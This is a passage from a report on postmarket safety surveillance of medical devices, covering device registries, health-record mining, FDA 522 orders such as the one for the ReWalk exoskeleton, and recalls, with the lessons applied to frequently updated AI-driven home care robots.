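The cases also show that detecting a failure can depend heavily on doctors who keep their own records. A third family of leads, Biotronik's Linox, had a high failure rate that became public only through small registries independent of the manufacturer, according to *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate*. A hospital can run such a registry because it implants hundreds of leads, but a household has too few care robots to do the same.

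### Watching a registry as data arrive

The Australian hip registry reported its findings annually, and people kept receiving the ASR between reports. A project called DELTA tested whether software could monitor a registry continuously. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) used DELTA to study the Mynx, a device that seals the hole in the groin artery after doctors treat a blocked heart artery. They chose the Mynx because they already suspected a problem.

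A simple comparison of the Mynx with other closure devices could have been misleading. If doctors preferred the Mynx for older patients, for example, it would look worse than it was. DELTA therefore used 15 facts about each case, including age, sex, weight and diabetes, to estimate how likely the patient was to get a Mynx. It paired each Mynx patient with someone who had been almost equally likely to get one but received a different device. Every three months it added new data, matched the patients again and raised an alert if the difference in complications was larger than chance would explain.

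The study covered 73,124 Mynx patients from January 2011 to September 2013. Complications such as bleeding occurred in 1.2% of them and 0.8% of the matched patients. The first alerts came within 12 months. Resnic and colleagues then confirmed every alert in a separate sample of 48,992 patients, which makes a chance finding very unlikely.

A doctor would not notice a difference this small, since one who treats 250 patients would see about three complications instead of two. The relative risk was greater for women, people with diabetes and people aged 70 or over, so a registry can also identify groups for whom a device is especially risky. Identifying such groups would matter for care robots, whose users differ widely in strength, balance and speech.

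In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues added 36,693 earlier cases that were already in the registry and reran the analysis as if DELTA had been monitoring since July 2009. DELTA would have raised the alert in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. Doctors implanted another 24,949 Mynx devices in the year between the two alert dates.

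Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications, which looks too high. The difference between the two complication rates (1.20% and 0.73%) amounts to about 516 extra complications across all 109,857 Mynx patients in their analysis. Their figure seems to include complications that patients would have had with another device anyway.

The registry also stopped following patients when they left hospital, and it did not record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery, which could affect the risk of bleeding. An equivalent registry for care robots would need to collect data mostly outside hospital, including data on falls and injuries at home. It would also need to match each robot's user with a similar person who had a different robot or none.

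To get enough data, Majithia and colleagues grouped closure devices with the same mechanism and implanted parts into "device families". An engineer can check that two such devices work alike. Grouping the AI models in care robots this way would be harder to justify, because two versions of a model can have the same name and architecture but respond differently when someone loses their balance.

### Hip failures hidden in clinical notes

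Where no registry exists, hospitals' electronic health records may contain the same information, though much of it is in doctors' notes rather than structured fields. Callahan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, trained software to find hip implant failures in Stanford Health Care's records.

Labelling thousands of notes by hand would have been expensive, so Callahan and colleagues wrote 50 rough rules. One rule rejects a complication that appears under "past medical history", because it is probably not current. The rules often conflicted or made mistakes, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each one was and combine their outputs into labels, then trained a neural network on those labels.

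Among 2,704 patients with a single hip implant, billing and procedure codes showed only 78 revisions. Adding clinical notes raised the total to 519. The combined data also showed a clear difference between implants in the risk of revision, although the codes alone showed no significant difference.

The larger number may be unreliable. It amounts to about one revision for every five patients, whereas Graves reports that 95% of Australian patients still have a functioning joint after 10 years. Stanford may treat harder cases, but errors probably contributed too. In a test on notes that people had checked, about a quarter of the revisions the software identified were wrong, and it missed about 41% of the real ones. Such software is better at suggesting which implants to investigate than at measuring how often they fail.

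The notes of patients who later had a revision contained an average of 4.97 mentions of hip pain beforehand, compared with 3.23 for patients who had no revision. A similar search could help detect slow harms from care robots by looking for owners whose notes increasingly mention weakness or unsteadiness.

Clinical notes would rarely mention the robot. A surgeon records which hip implant was used, but a doctor treating a broken hip may write only that the patient fell at home. Even for implants, Callahan and colleagues could identify only the manufacturer and model, not the serial or lot number. Investigators could learn a lot from health records about what happened to a robot's user, but they would need another source to identify the robot and what it was running.

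### Implants that report on themselves

A modern defibrillator can supply some of that information itself. It measures its battery, the electrical resistance of its leads and the shocks it gives, and can send the results to a clinic over a network. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* describes how clinics divide the resulting alerts into red and yellow. Red alerts, such as a low battery or an abrupt change in a lead's resistance, need a rapid response. Yellow alerts, such as a gradual rise in the energy needed to pace the heart, can usually wait. Each clinic also has to set aside time to read the alerts and decide who will contact the patient.

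The need for someone to read the data is easy to overlook in a care robot. Data on a weakening gripper are useless if the maker has nobody to read them, because a household has no clinic to do it instead.

After the Fidelis recall, Medtronic wrote software, the Lead Integrity Alert, that checks the defibrillator's own data for electrical signals typical of a failing lead. When the software finds them, it warns the patient and makes the defibrillator wait longer before giving a shock, so that brief bursts of noise are less likely to trigger one. *Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010) describes it as the first approved download to improve implanted defibrillators that were already working normally. Patients received the software during a routine office visit, not remotely.

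The software cut the risk of needless shocks by almost half compared with conventional monitoring, according to HealthExec's *Downloadable software reduces inappropriate ICD shocks by 50%*. The Gray Sheet's *Research In Brief* summarizes a study at the Minneapolis Heart Institute. Among patients whose leads failed, needless shocks were the first sign of trouble in 69% of the 26 without the alert and 17% of the 23 with it. These groups were small, but a study independent of the manufacturers, *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks*, found a similar pattern. When leads failed, 9% of patients with some form of lead alert received needless shocks, compared with 27% of those without one.

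Medtronic's software download is a strong argument against treating every software change as a hazard. The leads were still breaking, and Medtronic put the risk of major complications from surgery to remove them at 1.4% to 7.3%. The download gave patients some protection without an operation. A robot's maker could similarly send an update that slows the arm when its motor shows signs of wear.

Such a fix also makes the surveillance data harder to interpret. Anyone who counted only needless shocks would have seen them fall and might have concluded that the leads had improved. To understand the trend, an analyst has to know which patients got the new software and when.

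Self-monitoring also detects only what the sensors measure. Most of the Riata leads with wires outside their insulation were electrically normal, so the defibrillators could not detect the damage. Similarly, a robot's motor sensors can detect a slipping arm but not bad advice given by the robot.

### What logs from a fleet of robots could show

A robot has more sensors than a defibrillator and more room to store data. It could log every time it helped someone stand, how much force it used and whether the person's weight shifted suddenly. It could also log dropped objects, emergency stops, failed calls, requests it did not understand and takeovers by a remote operator.

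These logs would supply a much better denominator than the number of robots sold. If 1,000 of the imagined robots each help their owner to stand eight times a day, they assist 112,000 times in the two weeks that a version lasts. If the arm slips 30 times with one version and 90 times with the next, the maker can compare the rates even though no one has reported a fall.

The maker could then check the recordings to see whether the robot was responding to a different posture, gripping less firmly or just helping heavier people. It would not need to wait for someone to be hurt. Logs would improve most on adverse-event reports by capturing near misses, which hardly anyone reports.

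Logs are much weaker evidence about what happens to the person. A robot may record a normal transfer and leave the room before its owner falls. Even with excellent logs from a fleet, a registry or health records would still be needed to identify who went to hospital.

### Why a serial number does not identify the version

To combine registries, health records and device data, investigators must know which software version was running when the harm occurred. They can't determine this from the usual identifiers. The FDA requires most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier. One part identifies the manufacturer and the version or model of the device, and another can include the lot number, serial number and date of manufacture. This works well for a hip implant because its design doesn't change after surgery.

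A robot's serial number identifies its body, and the same body may run 26 AI models in a year without any change to its label. FDA rules call for a new identifier when a change produces a new "version or model", but they let the company set the limits within which devices count as the same version or model. A company could decide that all 26 AI models fall within those limits.

Two robots of the same model can run different software versions on the same day, because makers often send an update to some machines before others, and a robot with a poor internet connection may miss it altogether. The date of an accident is therefore not enough to identify the version a robot was running. The robot's list of updates also won't include changes that a supplier makes to a hosted model.

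A useful record would need at least the following:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact AI model, software and hardware | To find other robots that may have the same fault |
| Prompts and settings | The same model can act differently under different instructions or force limits |
| Sensor data from before, during and after the event | To see what the person was doing and whether the robot could have known |
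| The model's commands and the motors' actual movements | To separate a bad decision from a mechanical failure |
| Interventions by the user, a remote operator or the safety controller | To establish who or what was in control |
| The time of each entry, from a single clock | To put events in order and match them to updates |

Suppose a robot is helping its owner stand, and its arm opens before the owner is fully upright, causing a fall. If the log contains no command to open, the motor or gripper is the likely cause. If the model gave the command while the sensors showed the owner still leaning forward, the model or its instructions are at fault. If the sensors wrongly showed the owner standing straight, the problem may be a dirty camera. Investigators could not distinguish these cases without a record of the commands and sensor data.

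The record should also include what the model produced, because a general AI model can give different answers to the same input. An engineer who reruns the scene may see the robot behave correctly. To test whether an old version was prone to the error, the engineer has to run it many times, which is possible only if someone kept a copy. A robot maker can archive its own models, but a supplier may retire a hosted model, making this test impossible.

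### Black boxes and mock accident investigations

Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades for much the same reason. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they saw it as part of making robots' makers and operators accountable.

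Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues developed the idea of an ethical black box for robots in RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), their later draft of an open standard, covers data from sensors, motors and control decisions. A common format would let an outside investigator read records from different companies' robots without relying on each company's engineers to interpret them.

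A recorder is useful only if somebody investigates. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), by Winfield, Jirotka and four co-authors, describes an older woman who lives at home with an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help but did not, and bruises on her legs suggest it may have run into her. The investigators have to work out whether the robot caused the fall, made it worse or only failed to respond.

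The project designed mock accidents to practise answering such questions. Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who combine the robot's data with interviews and physical evidence, as air accident investigators do. This is a sensible way to find out what a recorder leaves out. If the investigators cannot tell whether the robot noticed the woman on the floor, the designers know which data to add.

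Mock accidents test the investigation, not the robots, so they cannot show how often real robots fail. The investigators also know from the start that something went wrong. In a real home, a relative may assume that an 85-year-old simply fell and never ask for the recording.

Decisions by a general AI model are harder to trace than those of conventional software, where an engineer can often find the particular rule responsible. A log of the model's inputs and outputs doesn't necessarily show why it made a choice, and an explanation written by the model may not match the computation that produced the choice. The robot's black box recorder would still show which version of the model was running and what it did, which is enough to connect similar accidents even when nobody fully understands the cause.

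### Privacy at home and control of the records

A robot that helps someone to the bathroom at night may record them undressed. It also records visitors and paid carers who never agreed to be recorded, and a person with dementia may not understand what they are agreeing to. Families might reasonably refuse a robot that keeps these recordings, or switch off its recorder.

One solution is for the robot to store detailed data briefly and overwrite them unless something goes wrong. It could save a few minutes of video around a fall, an emergency stop or a sudden jolt. This protects privacy quite well, but it keeps data only on failures that the robot detects. If the robot dismissed someone's chest pain in conversation, nothing would trigger a save, and the recording would be overwritten before anyone looked for it.

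It makes sense to keep different data for different lengths of time. A list of versions, settings and update times takes up almost no space and reveals little about the owner, so it could be kept for the robot's whole life. Records of forces and joint positions reveal more, such as when someone gets out of bed, but far less than video does. Conversations are the hardest case because they may be the only evidence of bad advice, but people also discuss their health, money and families in them. Owners could choose to let reviewers read a sample, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

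The other objection is that the maker may hold the only copy of the data, which would leave the company most likely to be at fault in control of the evidence. Philips, for example, received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines and did not pass them on. Data could also be lost without any intent to hide it, if the maker deletes old logs to save money or goes out of business.

Makers can fairly object that copying intimate recordings to more places makes a leak more likely, but outsiders can check most of what matters without the recordings. The robot could keep its own encrypted copy of each log and send an independent body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The maker could also send that body regular totals for each version, such as the numbers of robots running it, assisted stands, slips and interventions. Investigators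 would ask for the detailed log only after a serious accident.

The Australian hip registry is a reasonable model for such a body. The surgeons' professional association owns it, the government has supported it from the start, and a law passed in 2009 secured its funding. It also has an advantage that a robot registry would lack, because surgeons fit every hip implant in an operating theatre, where a hospital records it. A household robot is delivered to the home, and unless the maker or the family registers it, nobody outside the company will know that a frail person has begun to depend on it.

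## Studies that the FDA orders after sale

Household robots have no registry, and a robot's maker may be the only one with its logs. But if the robot is a medical device, the FDA may be able to order the maker to study it and report the results. The FDA ordered such a study of a wearable robot that holds paralysed people upright, and closed the order seven and a half years later.

### Post-approval studies and 522 orders

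The FDA can order two kinds of study. The first, a post-approval study, is a condition that the agency attaches when it approves a device. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Medical Devices* (2015), the FDA can attach this condition only to devices that go through premarket approval or a separate route for rare diseases. These studies usually examine what a trial before sale was too short to show, such as how an implant performs over many years.

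A 522 order can come when a device goes on sale or at any time afterwards, and it can apply to devices that reached the market through 510(k) or De Novo. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* explains that the device must be in class II or III and meet at least one of four criteria:

- Its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.
- The FDA expects significant use in children.
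- Its maker intends it to stay in the body for more than a year.
- It sustains or supports life and people use it outside hospitals and similar facilities.

The imagined robot would probably reach the market through De Novo, so the FDA could not require a post-approval study. It could issue a 522 order under the first criterion, because a robot that lets go too early can break someone's hip. A battery-powered patient lift can drop someone too, but it is in class I, so the FDA cannot order a study of it.

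The FDA does not automatically order surveillance of every device that meets a criterion. In the rule that set up the current system, the agency promised to order surveillance only when necessary to answer a public health question, and to look for the least burdensome way to answer it (FDA, 2002). It also rejected the argument that it lacked authority to require clinical studies. That authority would matter for a care robot because the robot's logs are weak evidence about harm to its owner.

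The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study, according to MedDeviceGuide. The FDA can require up to 36 months of surveillance, or more if the manufacturer agrees. McCarty (2022) reports in *FDA’s final guidance for Section 522 studies puts industry on notice* that the agency's 2022 guidance calls for companies to enrol all participants within 24 months. A company that ignores its duties after sale risks fines, seizure of its products, a court injunction or prosecution.

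These deadlines are reasonable for a hip implant, but the imagined robot could go through 32 versions in the 15 months before its study had to begin.

### The ReWalk exoskeleton

The ReWalk is a motorized frame that people with paralysed legs wear to stand and walk. The wearer relies on it completely to stay upright. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo pathway in June 2014, after reviewing its engineering, a study of 30 people and an observational study of 16, according to MDedge.

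The FDA also issued a 522 order. It reasoned that if the device failed to prevent a fall, the wearer could suffer a brain injury, spinal injury or fracture, and a person helping the wearer could also be hurt (RAPS). The same reasoning would apply to a robot that steadies people as they stand up.

The manufacturer, then called Argo Medical Technologies, had until 28 September 2015 to start the study. The FDA wrote to the company in September 2014 and February 2015 about deficiencies in its plans. In August 2015 the company proposed substantial changes and asked for a meeting, according to MassDevice. The FDA sent a warning letter on 30 September, two days after the deadline, because the company had neither an approved plan nor a study.

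The public learned of the letter only when the FDA posted it online the following March, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA Warns Argo Medical Over Postmarket Requirements* (2016) reports. The company's shares then fell 13%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Maker of ReWalk wearable exoskeleton sees shares tumble on FDA warning letter*. Globes' *ReWalk fails to report FDA rebuke* criticized the company for not disclosing the letter. The company replied that it had answered the FDA within 15 business days and that restructuring the study had required further discussion.

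The threat of losing the US market seems to have worked better than the letters. ReWalk Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2020, says that in March 2016 the FDA agreed to let sales continue if the company started the study by 1 June and applied for a new clearance. The FDA wanted the new clearance because it believed that the company had changed the device, including a computer supplied with it. The FDA approved a study plan in May, and the study began on 13 June, almost two years after the order, with Stanford University as the lead site.

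According to Veeva, the study was meant to enrol 60 people and monitor their safety at home and in the community as well as in clinics. Syfrah (2016) lists serious adverse events and falls over 12 months among the main outcomes. The study was also meant to check whether the training for wearers and their companions was adequate.

By the end of 2020, only 12 people had enrolled in the study. Three had finished, and one was using the device in the community. The company blames unspecified "enrollment issues", but it probably had few people to recruit from. In 2015, the US Department of Veterans Affairs had adopted a national policy of providing the exoskeleton to eligible veterans, and five years later the company had placed just 24 units under it.

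A study this small provides very little evidence about safety. If none of 12 people had a serious injury, the true risk could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even if none of the 60 participants had one, the limit would be about 5%.

Adverse-event reports were more informative than the ordered study. From 2013 to 2017, the company reported users' falls and fractures to the FDA, and in August 2017 it began correcting its instructions to reduce the risk of lower-leg fractures. The study was supposed to find problems like this, but with so few participants it could hardly have found one so quickly.

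In March 2020 the FDA let the company supplement the study with data from ordinary use. The company, now called Lifeward, says the FDA told it in January 2022 that the order had been fulfilled. The FDA asked for a label change to reflect the findings, but the company's account of the decision does not describe them.

The order eventually led to a study and a label change, but this took seven and a half years. At the imagined robot's pace of updates, that period would have covered about 195 versions. The study covered the ReWalk Personal 6.0, but the company now sells the ReWalk 7, whose wrist control connects to the web, according to AccessGUDID's *ReWalk 7 Personal Exoskeleton*.

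### Metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh

Unlike the ReWalk order, which covered one new product, the FDA's largest use of 522 orders covered whole classes of implants that surgeons had been using for years. In 2011, a year after DePuy recalled the ASR, the FDA ordered studies of metal-on-metal hip implants because of damage from metal particles. In 2012 it ordered studies of surgical mesh after reports of severe pain and other complications. One major use of this mesh was to support pelvic organs that had dropped out of place (prolapse).

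The FDA ordered these studies after the problems were known. Problems with the ASR hip implant, for example, had already shown up in registries. The studies could show how common the harm was and which patients were most at risk.

By February 2015, most of the orders had become inactive. Many manufacturers had combined several orders into one study, and others no longer sold the device. A manufacturer may decide that a product is not worth the cost of studying, so an order can help remove a device from the market without producing any data. Removing the device protects future patients but gives no new information to people who already have the implant.

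The FDA later tightened the rules for both products. In 2016 it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements and moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse into class III. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for that use because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. Lawsuits, published research and adverse-event reports also put pressure on manufacturers, so the 522 orders alone do not explain these changes.

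Surgeons can also repair prolapse with the patient's own tissue, which gives researchers studying mesh a natural comparison group. For orthopaedic implants, the FDA seemed open to studies that examine patients only once, according to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that analysed the agency's database in 2024. A single examination can quickly find damage from an implant that has been in place for years. It would work badly for a care robot, because dozens of the robot's earlier versions might have contributed to its owner's weakness.

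### How many ordered studies finish

Estimates of how many studies finish vary widely, partly because researchers checked at different times. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* followed up the 28 devices whose small presale trials are described at the start of this report. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* covers a smaller set of newer products.

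| Studies | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 313 post-approval studies ordered from 2007 to early 2015 (GAO) | 20% by February 2015 | About 3 years on average; almost 7 for the longest |
| 392 studies under 522 orders from 2008 to early 2015 (GAO) | 8 studies (2%) by February 2015 | Delayed studies had already run for about 4 years on average |
| 33 FDA-required studies of devices approved in 2010 and 2011 (*Postmarket Clinical Evidence*) | 25 studies (76%) by January 2020 | Median of 5.1 years from start to reported results, including voluntary studies |
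| 10 FDA-required studies of devices that won extra Medicare payments (*Medical Devices Applying*) | 5 studies by September 2024 | Median of 3 years |

The 2% figure looks worse than it is because 108 of the 392 studies had merged into others. Even so, only 40 were still running, so most of the orders would never produce a study of their own. The 20% figure for post-approval studies also understates how many would eventually finish, since 72% were still under way.

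People outside the company and the FDA may be unable to read a study even after it is finished. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which only one in three FDA-mandated studies had been completed and published within eight to ten years of approval.

Completed studies sometimes lead to action. *Assessing the safety and effectiveness of devices* (2014) examined 223 post-approval studies that the FDA ordered from 2005 to 2011. The most common result of a finished study was a request to change the device's label, which followed 31 of them (53%). A new warning can help a surgeon choose between implants, but it would be much less useful to a robot owner who has dementia. The maker could change the robot's behaviour instead.

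The same research found that the FDA had never issued a warning letter or penalty over a post-approval study, however late. The agency did send ReWalk a warning letter over a 522 order, but delays are still common. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists 22 active orders covering 23 studies, of which twelve are "delayed" and one is "noncompliant". Two of the orders, both for artificial jaw joints, date from February 2011, and the newest is from January 2026.

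Several of the active orders concern products that resemble a care robot in some way. Four are for software that adjusts insulin doses, and two of those studies are delayed. The study of the SNOO, a motorized bassinet that parents use at home, is also delayed. Another delayed study is of a knee implant that records and transmits its own data, so automatic data collection is not enough to keep a study on schedule.

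Manufacturers have little reason to hurry these studies, because the device is already on sale. Patients have little reason to enroll in them, since they can get the device without filling in questionnaires. Epstein Becker Green's clients told the firm that users do not want to bother with such studies and that meaningful ones are hard to design.

These delays weaken a common argument for faster authorization. GAO notes that patients can get a device sooner if the FDA accepts some of the evidence after sale rather than before, but that trade makes sense only if the evidence arrives. *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (National Academies, 2006) reports that in 2004 the head of the FDA's device centre admitted that many of the questions left until after sale "never get answered". The record of post-approval studies has improved since then, but not enough to justify authorizing a risky robot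 on the promise of a later study.

### What an average over 78 versions means

Suppose the FDA orders a three-year study of the imagined robot, and the study goes to plan. The maker recruits 300 homes before it starts, none drop out, and each robot helps its owner stand eight times a day. At 26 versions a year, the robots run 78 versions during the study.

At the end, the researchers divide all the falls by all the assisted stands. The result is an average of the versions' rates, weighted by how much people used each one:

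average rate = (use of version 1 × its fall rate + … + use of version 78 × its fall rate) ÷ total use

This average can hide a very dangerous version. Each version assists 33,600 stands in its two weeks. If a normal version causes one fall per 100,000 stands, the study should record about 26 falls in three years. If one version causes falls at ten times that rate, the expected total rises only to 29, a 12% increase that nobody could distinguish from chance.

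A study's average rate can also be out of date by the time the study ends. Suppose a robot improves, causing 2 falls per 100,000 stands in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The average is 1.17, more than twice the rate in the final year. If the same rates occurred in reverse order, the average would still be 1.17, but the robots in people's homes at the end would be causing 2 falls per 100,000 stands.

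If most participants joined in the second year, the first 26 versions would hardly affect the average, even though the earliest customers used them.

The average still measures what happens to people who live for three years with a robot that the maker keeps updating. This makes it useful for studying slow harms such as loss of leg strength, which no single version causes. Because the average reflects the maker's whole process for developing and releasing updates, it predicts future results only if that process stays much the same. For sudden failures such as falls, researchers need a study design that separates the versions.

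### Keeping some robots on an old version

The maker could keep a randomly chosen tenth of the robots on the same version for all three years as a comparison group. Researchers would compare each new version with the old one over the same two weeks. If falls rose in both groups during a heatwave, they would know not to blame the update.

Comparing each version with the same fixed reference is especially good for exposing gradual decline. If each version causes 1% more falls than the one before, nobody will notice any single change, but version 78 will cause more than twice as many falls as version 1.

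Keeping a comparison group on an old version raises an ethical problem, because the maker would be withholding improvements from people who may need them. The group would still have to receive security fixes and fixes for dangerous faults, such as one that makes the robot drop people. Each of these fixes would change the comparison, so in practice the "old" version would not stay the same for three years. Replacing it once a year, with some overlap to link one year's results to the next, would be fairer to participants and would still reveal most gradual changes.

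The manufacturer may also be unable to keep the old version running if a supplier hosts the AI model and retires it. To avoid this, the manufacturer would need a contract that guarantees access to the old model for the length of the study.

Researchers need a comparison group of similar people without a robot to learn whether owners would be better off without one, because comparing robots with one another cannot show this. They could randomly assign places on a waiting list, but few families would agree to wait three years, and some would buy another robot in the meantime. Matching owners with similar people in health records would be easier but less reliable, because families may buy a robot when a parent starts to decline. Epstein Becker Green found that many existing 522 studies do not require a comparison group.

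### Releasing updates at random

The maker could hold a large group of robots back for two weeks at a time instead of holding a small group back for years. For each update, a computer would choose half of the robots at random to receive it, while the others ran the previous version. No robot would ever be more than one version behind, and the study would contain a small randomized experiment for almost every update.

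Suppose the arm slips three times per 10,000 stands in November and five times per 10,000 in December, just after an update. Comparing only the two months would suggest that the new model caused the increase. But if robots still on the old version slip at the same rate in December, the cause is something else, perhaps thicker winter clothing.

The choice of which robots get an update first has to be random because makers often start with volunteers or owners of the newest hardware. These people may be healthier or better at using the robot, which would make new versions look safer than they are. Researchers should also count each robot in its assigned group, even if it was offline and missed the update. Otherwise, homes with poor internet connections would be overrepresented in the old-version group and distort the comparison. In a nursing home, where the same staff work with several robots,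 it would be better to assign all the robots in the building to the same group.

A two-week comparison can reveal a sudden increase in slips, but it is far too short to detect a loss of strength. A person who fell because of one version may also be weaker and more likely to fall with the next. Randomly reassigning people for each new version spreads those who are weaker evenly between the groups, but it cannot show which version started the decline that led to a late injury. This design also compares each version only with its predecessor, so it could miss the 1% decline that a permanent comparison group would reveal.

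Assigning updates at random would make owners part of an experiment, and some of them have dementia. A maker could argue that it already releases updates in stages and that randomizing the order adds no danger. This argument holds fairly well for a small change to how the robot fetches cups, but much less for a change to how it holds a person. For that kind of change, the owner or a legal representative should be able to refuse without losing the robot. The plan should also include criteria, set in advance, for stopping an update. An independent body should make the random assignments so that the maker cannot quietly move its frailest customers out of a group. An urgent safety fix should go to everyone at once, even though this ends the comparison.

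### Recording results by version

Both designs depend on recording every fall, slip and assisted stand, along with the exact version that was running. Keeping these records costs little, adds almost no risk for the owner and is worth doing even without random assignment. A 522 order could require it from the start, and the FDA could ask for results every few months rather than waiting for a final report.

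But each version would have very little data. In the 300-home study, a normal version should cause about a third of a fall on average in its two weeks, so most versions would have no falls and a few would have one or two. Researchers who tested all 78 versions at the usual 5% significance level would expect about four false alarms even if every version were equally safe.

Researchers could count slips instead, because slips are much more common. But a version could slip more often and still cause fewer falls if it got better at catching people afterwards. Before relying on slips, researchers would need evidence that slips predict injuries.

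Another solution is to combine similar versions, much as manufacturers combined several hip or mesh orders into one study. The maker would know best which versions are similar, but it would have a reason to group a bad version with nine good ones. The study plan should therefore set the rules for grouping before anyone sees the results. For example, the plan could require a new group whenever the maker retrains the model that controls the arm, but keep the same group when an update only adds exercise videos.

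## Recalls, and corrections sent over the air

When a report, registry or study shows that a device is dangerous, somebody has to deal with the units people already have. For a faulty hip implant, that can mean another operation. A robot's maker can often send new software overnight, which protects people much sooner but may leave no public record of the fault. That would lose useful evidence, because a recall also documents which product was faulty, what was wrong with it and how many units were in use.

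### From the decision to termination

A recall can be a removal or a correction. A removal takes the device away from where people use it, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. A correction leaves it in place while someone repairs, modifies, relabels or inspects it. New software that fixes a dangerous fault can therefore be a recall even if the robot stays in the home.

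A recall usually starts when a manufacturer decides to correct or remove a device. If the correction or removal reduces a risk to health, the company must report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, even if users' mistakes caused the problem. The company must describe the fault and any injuries, identify the devices (for example, by model or serial number), and state how many it is correcting or removing and who received them. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* does not list the software version among the required contents.

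The company also notifies its customers. The FDA's instructions still suggest telegrams or first-class letters, preferably with "medical device recall" in bold red type on the envelope. A letter is a poor way to warn a robot owner who has dementia. The robot could announce the recall, but a relative or carer should get the message too.

Meanwhile, the FDA evaluates the hazard and assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I recalls are the most serious, even though class I devices are those with the lowest risk. The table uses figures and examples from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), which analysed 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

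| Recall class | Expected harm | Example | Number of recalls | Average working days from start to termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 | 632 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags, which could make them wear out sooner | 3,468 | 479 |
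| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiry date | 116 | 396 |

The manufacturer may then carry out effectiveness checks, contacting customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the hazard, it may contact all of them, 10%, 2% or none. It also sends the FDA progress reports, generally every two to four weeks. The FDA terminates the recall when it decides the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product.

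### How much control the FDA has

Manufacturers started all 3,934 recalls voluntarily, and the FDA ordered none. In 96% of cases, the company had identified the problem itself. In another 145 cases, the FDA had told the company about a violation, and in one the agency formally requested a recall.

To order a recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to warn health professionals. It can require a recall only after offering the company a hearing. GAO reports that the FDA has used this power four times since receiving it in 1990, most recently in 1992. One of the four was for a defective wheelchair lift.

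The power to order recalls can be useful even when the FDA doesn't use it, because the threat of an order gives companies a reason to act first. But relying on voluntary recalls leaves the FDA with little say in how companies carry them out. Officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to a manufacturer's plan but cannot require them. In some cases the FDA wanted a company to contact patients, but the company thought it was enough to tell their doctors, and there may be no doctor involved when the device is a household robot.

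The FDA is also short of staff. Officials said they often don't review progress reports or check in person whether a recall has worked, because they have to concentrate on the most dangerous recalls and on the early stages of recalls. The FDA had started hiring three more people for this work, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs and whether it should seek stronger powers over voluntary recalls. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

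The shortage affects the termination of recalls most. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it missed that target in 74% of cases. That count is generous to the FDA, because GAO treated three months as 90 working days, which is more than four calendar months. For Class I recalls, the FDA took an average of 263 working days, or about a year. Of the 3,934 recalls, 62% were still ongoing and hadn't reached this stage.

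Some of this delay is only paperwork, because the manufacturer has already completed its planned actions. But a trade association told GAO that patients may avoid a useful device because its recall is still open, even though the company has fixed the problem. A family whose robot runs version 40 would learn very little from an open recall of version 12.

The early stages are faster, but still slow compared with software. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 working days to classify a class I recall, enough time for the imagined robot to receive about three updates. Since November 2024 the agency has issued "early alerts" about some potentially serious recalls before classifying them. In one case it warned the public three working days after the recall began.

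A manufacturer's first correction can also prove inadequate. In 2022 the FDA warned about a breathing tube that could block patients' airways, and two days later the tube's manufacturer gave customers new instructions for dealing with a blockage. In July 2024, after 77 complaints, including reports of deaths and brain injuries, the company told customers to stop using the tube.

### Why replacing hardware takes years

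Physical replacement is slow even when everyone agrees it is necessary. The Philips recall of 2021 covered more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators. GAO dates the breathing machine's removal from the market to 2024. At a rate of 10,000 a day, repairing or replacing 15 million machines would take about four years. While they waited, people with sleep apnoea had to choose between using a machine whose foam might be breaking down and sleeping without treatment.

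Software recalls used to be nearly as cumbersome. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 523 recalls attributed to software from 2002 to 2010. About 82% mentioned a software upgrade, but only 13 (2.5%) mentioned online availability, and none of those were class I recalls. For most class I recalls, the manufacturer sent someone to install the new software or had the device shipped back.

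Software can also limit the harm from a hardware fault, as Medtronic's download for defibrillator leads did, but someone may still have to replace the part. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* describes a 2018 update to Abbott's implanted defibrillators that made them vibrate if the battery started draining rapidly. The update gave patients time to get help but did not repair the battery.

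### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

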